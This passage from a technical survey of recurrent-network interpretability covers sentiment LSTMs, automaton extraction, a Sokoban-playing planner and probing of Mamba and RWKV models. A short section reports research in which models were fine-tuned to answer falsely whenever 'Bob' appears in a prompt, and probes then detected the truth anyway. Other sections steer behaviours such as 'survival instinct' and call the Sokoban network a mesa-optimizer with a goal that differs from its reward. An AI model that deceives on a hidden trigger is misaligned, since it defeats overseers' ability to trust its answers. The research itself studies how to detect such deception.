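Single units in the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews looked uninterpretable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its state. The search found roughly 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve, called a line attractor. The state can stay at any point on this curve, so its position can store a running score. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the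 slowest direction would still hold about 84 per cent of the first word's effect at the end, and the next two about 17 per cent.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then calculated how far each word moves the state along the slow direction. Words like "amazing" moved it one way, words like "horrible" moved it the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The output weights pointed along the same line. The network was therefore roughly counting positive and negative words. Nearly all the other networks did the same, whatever their design or training data.

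A much simpler model, the bag-of-words classifier, can also count words. It gives each word a fixed score and ignores word order. On Yelp it was 93.4 per cent accurate, compared with 95.1 for the LSTM, and on IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks with 88.5 per cent. The line attractor therefore explains only the part of the task that needs no recurrent network, not the effect of word order. The linear description was also off by about 10 per cent after a single step, and the errors built up over a review until a linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original.

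### How "not" changes the next word

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, examines how networks handle words that change the effect of later words. They first trained a GRU on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the score of the next word and "not" reversed the scores of the next four. Both words pushed the network's state off the line that tracked the running score. There, the network responded differently to the words that followed, so "bad" after "not" raised the score instead of lowering it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the number of words each one modified.

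A GRU trained on Yelp worked in a similar way. To find its modifiers, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the following word. The words with large effects included "not", "never" and "very", but also "zero" and "poisoning". Two sideways directions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between modifiers, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. After a modifier, the state returned to the line within five to ten words.

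Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the sideways component of the state after every word, the network stopped handling context but still added up the scores of individual words. The network's starting state also lay off the line, in a position similar to its state after "extremely", and this gave extra weight to the opening words of a review. Removing the starting state's components in the two sideways directions caused 68 more errors on the test set, while removing its components in two random directions made no difference.

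They then added what they had learned to the bag-of-words classifier by giving each word extra scores that applied after a modifier and faded with distance. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. The new classifier still fits into one formula, with four fitted scores per word. Its similar accuracy doesn't prove that it makes the same mistakes as the GRU.

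*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) applied the method to recurrent networks that sort user requests by purpose. Each request moved the network's state towards an outer region for one purpose, but the number and kind of fixed points varied with network size and between LSTMs and GRUs. The near-uniform mechanism that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found for sentiment may therefore depend heavily on the simplicity of that task.

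### Extracting an automaton

A network trained on a task with a yes-or-no answer can be described even more simply, as a finite automaton. This has a list of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol, and a mark on the states in which it accepts the sequence. The toy quotation cell, for example, is in effect an automaton with two states, "inside" and "outside".

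Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a classic learning algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to queries, which they obtained from the trained network. Finding out whether the network accepts a given sequence only requires running it, but it is hard to check whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all sequences. To approximate this check, they built a second automaton by dividing the network's state space into regions, starting with a single region. Whenever the two automata disagreed, the researchers ran the network on a sequence that could show which was wrong. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave the sequence to the learning algorithm as a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, they split one of them.

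They tested this on seven standard small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, such as all sequences that never contain three 0s in a row. For each language they trained a two-layer GRU with 100 units per layer, and they recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds every time. They also trained GRUs and LSTMs on 54 random languages, and in 36 cases recovered the exact language the network was trained on. An older method, which divides the range of each unit into equal intervals, often produced automata with over 60,000 states for the same kind of network.

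The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was 100 per cent accurate on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the LSTM also wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". But it could not describe this network. After about three minutes, it produced a 134-state automaton that agreed with the network hardly more often than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent what the LSTM had learned.

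Even a perfect automaton matches the network only in which sequences it accepts, so it can reach level 5 for the network's answers without contributing anything at level 4.

### Counting

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses, which requires counting how many parentheses are open. A finite automaton needs a separate state for every possible count, so it can only handle nesting up to some fixed depth. The learning algorithm extended its automaton by one level of nesting with each counterexample, and had reached depth 8 when the 400-second time limit ran out.

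An LSTM has no such limit in principle, as its equations show. Suppose a cell's forget and input gates both stay at 1, and its candidate g is +1 for an opening parenthesis, −1 for a closing one and 0 for anything else. The update cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g then becomes

```
cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + g
```

Reading the five characters ((a)) gives c the values 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so c is the number of parentheses still open. In theory the gates and the candidate never reach 1, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so with large enough weights the values round to 1.

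A GRU cannot count in this way. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range. The state of a plain recurrent network with tanh stays in the same range. Both networks have to fit every count into this fixed interval, and when the counts get high enough, neighbouring values are too close together for the computer to store as different numbers. A plain network can count without a fixed limit if it uses ReLU instead of tanh, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

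This argument is about what a network can represent, not what it will learn in training. The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on parentheses made no errors on about 44,600 training sequences, yet their search found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted.

### Turning networks into programs

A program can describe counters and sums, which a short list of states cannot. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a method that automatically converts a trained recurrent network into Python code. For each task, MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves it perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the outputs, groups the hidden states into clusters, and tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the transitions between clusters.

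Binary addition is the clearest example. The network reads one digit of each number at a time, and its hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. In the resulting program, the new output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three input bits (the two digits and the old carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. This is ordinary column addition in base two. Michaud and colleagues used formal verification to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length.

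MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Fourteen of the 32 were easy tasks that only required the network to repeat an earlier number or add up numbers it had read. MIPS failed on balanced parentheses, on finding the largest number so far, and on most addition with a modulus. In some failures, the clusters were so noisy that a few entries in the transition table were wrong. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network stored information in continuous values that did not form clusters.

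The success rate is also somewhat inflated, because Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly and chose the simplest network for each remaining task. Language models are not selected for how easily they can be converted into short programs.

### Storage by size instead of direction

Methods like these work only if a network stores information in a form they can detect. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a form that most methods would miss. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them, and examined how the state at the end of the input stored the whole sequence.

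The researchers first guessed that each position had its own set of directions. If so, replacing the values along the directions for position three with those from another sequence should change only the third symbol. They then guessed that the network stored pairs of neighbouring symbols in this way. The table gives the percentage of edits that had the intended effect.

| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
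|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Size for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Both guesses failed for the two smallest networks, although these repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly. When Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates, they saw that those of the small networks closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The number 352 stores three digits in a similar way, at scales of 100, 10 and 1. Changing its middle digit from 5 to 7 means adding 2 × 10. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, the researchers likewise added

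```
s(j) · (B − A)
```

where A and B are learned vectors for the two symbols and s(j) is the scale for that position. They called this an onion representation, because the symbols lie in layers that share the same directions. The last row of the table shows that these edits usually worked. In the largest network, by contrast, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, which froze a separate set of units for each symbol.

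The edits by size also worked on the large networks, so their success alone does not show that a network lacks separate directions. The evidence that the small networks lack them is that the other two kinds of edit failed, but a fault in the search for directions could in principle explain this. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran the search on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. The search succeeded on these networks, which makes a fault less likely.

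The result also suggests that a smaller network is not always easier to understand. The smallest GRUs apparently lacked the capacity for the tidy solution and learned one that was harder to recognise.

### The strictest test

ARC, which published AlgZoo in January 2026, has the most demanding standard for explaining a network. It requires deriving the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples and counting the errors. The more practical of two ways to judge such an estimate is to check whether it comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

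The stricter one, which ARC calls surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the facts about the weights that an explanation includes without deriving them, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy. Understanding is full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients and about 22 for a near-perfect match between two pairs of coefficients. ARC considered the total of about 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation required.

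ARC mainly studied plain recurrent networks with ReLU that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. Such a network is exactly linear for any given pattern of active and inactive units, so ARC could analyse it one pattern at a time. This worked for the ten-parameter network, which reads only two numbers, but the number of patterns grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to treat many patterns together. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC considers the network "more-or-less" fully understood.

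The 432-parameter network has 16 units and reads ten numbers. ARC's account of it starts with units 2 and 4, whose approximate update is

```
u₂ ← ReLU(u₂ + u₄)
u₄ ← ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄)
```

where both right-hand sides use the old values. Given the numbers 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair (u₂, u₄) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7), then (1.2, 0). The sum of the two units is 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2, which is always the largest number so far. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

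Two of the other units that ARC explained each track the maximum with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is 99 per cent accurate. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one, so the handmade network shows how the task can be done more than how the trained network does it.

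ARC set the accuracy of this network as an open challenge, and readers of the post took it up. One found that the signals into four of the units depended almost entirely on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest had appeared. A formula using these three quantities explained 99 per cent of the variation, though this reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce it. Keane set all inputs except the largest two to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 per cent, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any unit sharply reduced accuracy, so the eleven units that ARC had not explained also contribute to it.

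Keane also worked out that the state follows a spiral over time and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. This is substantial progress in understanding how the network represents its answer. But these findings came largely from observing the network's activity, and ARC's challenge requires deriving the accuracy from the weights. No one appears to have published an estimate for this network that matches random sampling.

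### Network size and task size

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to describe. The GRUs that Weiss and colleagues trained on the seven small languages have about 90,000 weights each, and an automaton with at most five states reproduces each one's answers. ARC's network has only 432 weights and is still hard to describe. This is partly because the standards differ. An automaton only has to match the network's answers, while ARC wants to know why the weights produce them. The task also matters, because the small languages need only a few distinct states, whereas finding the second-largest of ten numbers requires tracking continuous quantities and their positions at the same time.

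Predicting text is far harder than either because it requires a probability for every possible next word, and nobody knows of a short list of states or rules that could supply these probabilities. None of these methods appears to have produced a complete description of a recurrent language model. The closest result on real text was for sentiment classification, where the output is a single yes or no and a simple word count is already right 93 per cent of the time on Yelp.

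## A recurrent Sokoban player reverse-engineered after the switch

Probably the most detailed account of how an LSTM's weights produce its behaviour dates from 2025, about seven years after transformers replaced LSTMs for text. The network it describes plays Sokoban, a puzzle game that requires planning dozens of moves ahead. It has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network that ARC could only partly explain.

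### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used in this research have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are always walls.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used Sokoban to test whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to plan. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries moves and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earn more reward. The network had no built-in search procedure and no separate component for predicting what a move would do.

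Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, consists of convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer's state is a stack of maps, called channels, with one value for every square of the board. The update follows the usual LSTM equations, except that each square takes its input mainly from itself and its eight neighbours, through a small table of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square. Unlike in a standard LSTM, the output gate uses tanh, so it can be negative. The best-studied version has three layers of 32 channels and runs all three layers for three repetitions, called ticks, per move.

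This network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board did not change during those steps, so the network must have used them for further computation.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, retrained the network and released its 1.29 million weights. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported that six extra thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. They also found that it often walked in a circle before touching any box, even though every step costs reward. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 per cent of the circles in the first five moves, so most of them probably served to give the network more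 time to think.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted far better from the network's cell state than from the board itself. While the player stood still for five steps, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. They seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

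To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, one offering a short and a long route for the player and the other offering the same choice for a box. They added the probes' directions to the cell state to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Doing this in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and push the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random directions of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively. This is strong level 3 evidence, but it doesn't show how the weights construct a plan.

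### Channels that store moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

| Group | Channels | What a strong value marks |
|---|---|---|
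| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the player will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are called path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels cover the moves after that, so the network can plan two pushes from the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

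Taufeeque and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to the network in their 2024 study. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, usually in a cleaner form. Strobelt and colleagues, by contrast, had found that single units in text LSTMs rarely meant anything on their own.

### How a plan grows

The layers that process the image are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied them together to get kernels that map the image directly to the LSTM's gates. These kernels start the plan by producing the first activations in the path channels, next to boxes, targets and the player.

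Other kernels, which they called plan-extension kernels, then lengthen the path. Consider an idealised corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. In the box-right channel, the first marks appear on square 1, where the box stands, and on square 5, from which a push to the right reaches the target. At each update, a forward kernel marks the square to the right of a marked one, and a backward kernel marks the square to its left:

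```
Square      1   2   3   4   5   6
Start       →   .   .   .   →   target
Update 1    →   →   .   →   →   target
Update 2    →   →   →   →   →   target
```

After two updates, the two halves of the path have met. Negative contributions at the box and the target stop the path from running past them. Other kernels produce turns by passing marks between channels for different directions. These kernels are weaker than the ones for straight lines, so the network normally extends a path straight ahead and turns only when something blocks it.

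Walls also produce negative values, and the extension kernels spread these back along the path as they do positive ones. In one level, the path growing back from the target went straight at a junction and later hit a wall. The negative value travelled back and weakened that branch until the other branch took over. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

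They repeated this intervention at points in 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. FAR.AI had seen a simpler form of this mechanism in 2023. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network in which negative values spread back from dead ends, and an intersection turns negative if all the values reaching it are negative.

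When several routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route suppressed the other within two steps, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two channels.

Finally, the network turns the plan into a move. Kernels copy the box's path into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. Four of the next-action channels pick out the move at the player's current square, and four others spread it over the whole board, where the final layers can read it. The account follows the weights most of the way from the image to the move, so its main parts are at level 4.

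### Tests of the account

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the board and the other channels. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not simply due to the number of channels.

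They also edited channels in 10,000 game situations to make the player choose a different move. The table compares the success rates with those of the probes from 2024.

| What the researchers edited | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels, player's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5 |
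| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7 |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, since those channels come just before the output. The box-channel result is more informative because an edited push still has to pass through the rest of the mechanism. The agent channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included many situations in which the player was pushing one. For box movement, the channels lead the probe by only 3.8 points, not much more than the margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points.

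If the network keeps whichever path connects first, it should sometimes take a longer route. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network took the longer one. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. So the network has no direct preference for short routes, although training penalised every step, and it usually takes them because they connect sooner.

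Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and that its learned goal differs slightly from the reward. In 2024, the FAR.AI team had reported, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans by their value. The later paper shows competing paths, but whether a path's strength counts as a value depends partly on how "value" is defined.

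### A level sixteen times larger

The account also helped to fix a failure on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its final layers, which contain about 0.8 million of its weights, work only at that size. FAR.AI had therefore replaced them with a small probe that chose the same move as the original layers 77.9 per cent of the time. With the probe, the network solved one winding level at 20 × 20 but failed when the researchers enlarged it to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. They found the reason in the path channels, where the marks faded as the path grew and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

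Taufeeque and colleagues responded by strengthening the kernels that update the hidden state, and the network then solved the 40 × 40 level. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 worked and 1.4 caused the plan to get stuck in a loop. A factor of 1.2 also raised the size limit on a family of zigzag levels from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25.

This success confirms that plans fade with distance. It is weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that read the hidden state. Scaling only those of the path channels did not work as well.

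The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. An automatic labelling method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of four more networks with different random starting weights. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues claim only to have "partially" reverse-engineered the network. Besides leaving 21 channels unlabelled, they could not explain when the player interrupts work on one box to move another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan. The extension kernels also look tidier when averaged than they do individually. Many of those plotted have the idealised pattern, but most do not. Nobody has used the account to calculate how often the network solves a puzzle, so the account does not reach level 5.

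### From a board to text

The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board, which made the analysis much easier. The researchers could display a channel as a map and compare it with recorded moves. They could also draw the connection between two channels as a picture of nine weights that holds for the whole board. For each gate, 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights connect a layer's channels to their previous values. In each layer of the English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the corresponding number is 650 × 650 = 422,500, and the order of the units has no meaning. Researchers also have no complete list of what a language model's state should contain, so they have no equivalent of the recorded moves to compare it with.

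The layout may have helped the network learn the algorithm, as well as making it easier for researchers to read. Guez and colleagues also trained ordinary LSTMs, which have no maps or kernels, on Sokoban. The best solved only 74 per cent of levels, and a smaller one did no better with extra thinking time. Reverse-engineering one of these LSTMs would be a useful step towards understanding networks that process text, but nobody appears to have done it.

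The DRC keeps its plan mostly by rewriting the hidden state at every tick, whereas the number units in the English LSTM preserve a value in the cell state by keeping their forget gates open. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's forget gates with their average values at the start of each move, its performance fell by only 2.7 per cent. Doing the same to the cell state lowered it by 21.3 per cent. The network solved no levels when they averaged the hidden state, the input gate, the candidate or the output gate.

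The method of labelling single coordinates, reading the weights between them and testing the result by intervention does carry over. Lakretz and colleagues had worked in much the same way. The Sokoban result also shows that recurrence alone does not rule out a detailed explanation in terms of weights.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly concerned performance. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, with similar non-recurrent ones on Sokoban and on predicting web text. The recurrent networks did best with two to four layers, while the others benefited from more. Anokhin and colleagues also applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to two recurrent networks on Sokoban, one with two layers and one with four. The four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer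 network caught up within a few moves, which suggests that it continued planning as it played. *Looped Actor* (2026) used Sokoban to study networks that process the same observation repeatedly before acting. No work from 2026 appears to have extended the account of the DRC's weights or applied its approach to an LSTM trained on text.

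## Transformer tools applied to newer recurrent language models

From 2023 on, new recurrent networks came close to transformers of the same size at predicting text. Researchers already had tools for looking inside transformers and began to try them on the new models. The results show how much of what they had learned about one architecture applies to another.

### A simpler state update and a residual stream

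An LSTM has to read its training text one step at a time because its gates depend on the previous hidden state, as Peng, Alcaide and colleagues point out in *RWKV* (2023). Mamba, which Gu and Dao released in December 2023, removes this dependency. For each channel of a layer, the update is

```
hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ · xₜ
yₜ = cₜ · hₜ + d · xₜ
```

Here x is the channel's input, h is the list of numbers that forms its recurrent state, and y is its output. The factor a is always between 0 and 1 and works like a forget gate. But a, b and c depend only on what the layer receives as input, not on the layer's old state. The update is therefore linear in the previous state, and two steps can merge into one of the same form:

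```
h₂ = (a₂·a₁) · h₀ + (a₂·b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂)
```

A graphics processor can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. The simpler update also limits what a layer can do. For example, the toy quotation cell would not work in a Mamba layer, because what the cell writes depends on its own previous value.

RWKV, which Peng and colleagues described in May 2023, keeps a running weighted average of earlier inputs. The weight of each input depends on its content and shrinks with every step, at a rate learned separately for each channel during training. The largest RWKV model had 14 billion parameters.

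Both designs stack many layers, 40 in that RWKV model and 64 in the largest of the original Mamba models. They hold information in the residual stream, as a transformer does, and in each layer's recurrent state, which passes from one position to the next. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues analyzed had two layers and no residual stream.

### Recurrent layers in current models

A fixed-size state makes it hard to recall exact details of a long text, so developers often combine recurrent layers with some attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has 60 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race*. Its recurrent layers are a type called Gated DeltaNet. Qwen3.6-27B followed in April with 64 layers in the same pattern, as *Alibaba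 publie Qwen3.6-27B qui bat Claude 4.5 Opus sur Terminal-Bench* reports.

In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet with a new, sparser kind of attention. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (PyTorchKR, 2026) and *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) both describe it as an early look at Qwen4's architecture. Qwen was publishing Qwen4 models by early December. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 combines attention with layers of Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Explaining how these models work again requires accounting for a recurrent state, as it did with LSTMs.

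### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo and colleagues ran the first broad test in April 2024, using three tools from transformer research. For one of these, steering, they took multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as "survival instinct" and averaged the difference in the residual stream between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. They then added a multiple of this average difference to the residual stream while the model answered.

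For a fair comparison, Mamba (2.8 billion parameters) and BTLM (3 billion), a transformer trained on the same text, were both fine-tuned. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. This gap is weak evidence that Mamba is harder to steer, because each maximum is the best result over all layers and the two come from different behaviours (survival instinct in Mamba, hallucination in BTLM). Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In models with 7 billion parameters, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV than in the transformer Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV were more consistent from layer to layer.

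Paulo and colleagues also computed a steering difference from the recurrent state, which a transformer does not have. This worked too, but steering the state and the residual stream together was only slightly more effective than steering one of them. They suspected that changes to the residual stream already reach the state. In one demonstration, they took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. One addition was enough because the recurrent state carried it forward, whereas steering through the residual stream normally requires an addition at every new word.

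The second tool, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. It applies a small learned linear map to the residual stream at that layer, then passes the result through the model's own output layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth and were better with the learned map than with the output layer alone. The lens relies on no part of the architecture except the residual stream.

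They also fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and trained linear probes only on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered truthfully. On harder questions with "Bob", the Mamba probes still distinguished true from false, scoring above 70 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Probes on BTLM did about as well. This is level 2 evidence, whereas the steering results are level 3.

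### Facts and names in Mamba

In the same month, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the places where Mamba recalls facts. They ran the 2.8-billion-parameter model on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its internal values. They then replaced Jordan with Pelé, copied one saved value into the new run, and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" returned:

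```
effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)
```

Across 400 facts, the last part of the subject's name stood out in the early and middle layers, and the end of the prompt stood out in the late layers. Earlier work had found the same two places in GPT models.

Sharma and colleagues also inserted false facts by making a small, targeted change to one weight matrix, a method that other researchers had developed for transformers. It worked best on the matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream. In another test, they replaced the model's processing of a relation, such as which sport a person plays, with a linear formula. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia, a transformer of the same size.

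One transformer tool transferred only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can set the attention between two chosen positions to zero to test whether the model still answers correctly. Mamba has no single number to set to zero, because information from an earlier word first passes through a convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, and then merges into the state. Sharma and colleagues could only replace a word's contribution with an average value, which hid the word from all later positions at once. The results looked similar to those for transformers, but the researchers could not isolate the role of the final position.

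*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) went further towards identifying a circuit, using a task that researchers had already analysed in a transformer. After "When Anna, Ben and Carl arrived at the park, Carl and Anna gave a ball to", the model should predict "Ben". A 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters succeeded about 96 per cent of the time.

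The researchers first stopped every layer from passing useful information between positions, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Every final set included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first. In that layer, the convolution moves each name one position forward before it enters the state, though they could not explain why. They averaged the values that layer 39 receives for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95 per cent of the time.

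A name's average from one of the first three positions also worked in the other two, but it worked much less well for the later mentions. Some earlier layer must therefore have marked the later mentions as repeats. After layer 39, almost all the information that matters is at the end of the prompt. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cut the layer's connections from all other positions, the accuracy of a reduced circuit fell only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

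This is a partial circuit whose parts are mostly whole layers. The analysis did not trace individual weights, or explain how the earlier layers detect repeats and how the later ones turn the result into a word. Lakretz and colleagues' account of the LSTM has a similar gap, because they could not say what makes unit 1150 respond to subjects and verbs.

### Separating the two memories of a hybrid

Hybrids allow a more direct test of what a recurrent state contributes. After reading a text, a hybrid holds two memories: an attention cache, with keys and values for every earlier position, and a fixed-size recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had a model read a context, erased one of these memories, and then asked a question. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and the 3-billion-parameter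 Falcon-H1, which runs Mamba and attention side by side in each layer.

The two memories turned out to do very different work:

| Task | Only the attention cache | Only the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value or a list item | 64 to 98 per cent of normal accuracy | zero |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | about 1 per cent accuracy | 70 to 80 per cent of normal accuracy |
| Keep up a persona | weak | 3 to 5 times the score with the cache alone |

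A model that had read "Answer only in French" could name French as the requested language when it had only the cache, but it replied in English to a greeting. With only the recurrent state, it replied in French. RWKV's French story about dogs fits this result.

Erasing a memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so part of the damage could come from that unfamiliar condition. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also swapped memories between two contexts that differed in both a stored value and the requested language. For at least 99 per cent of items, the model gave the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language of the context that supplied the state. This mostly resolves the concern, although the cache and state still come from different texts. The test also can't show which layers originally computed the information, because the attention layers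 compute their keys and values from a residual stream that recurrent layers have already changed.

The errors the models made when they had only the recurrent state suggest what it stores. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models often wrongly confirmed that "sleep" had been in it. They also accepted "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely did so when only one of its two parts had appeared. The state apparently preserved meanings and parts of words without recording which parts belonged together.

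### Who looks up the answer

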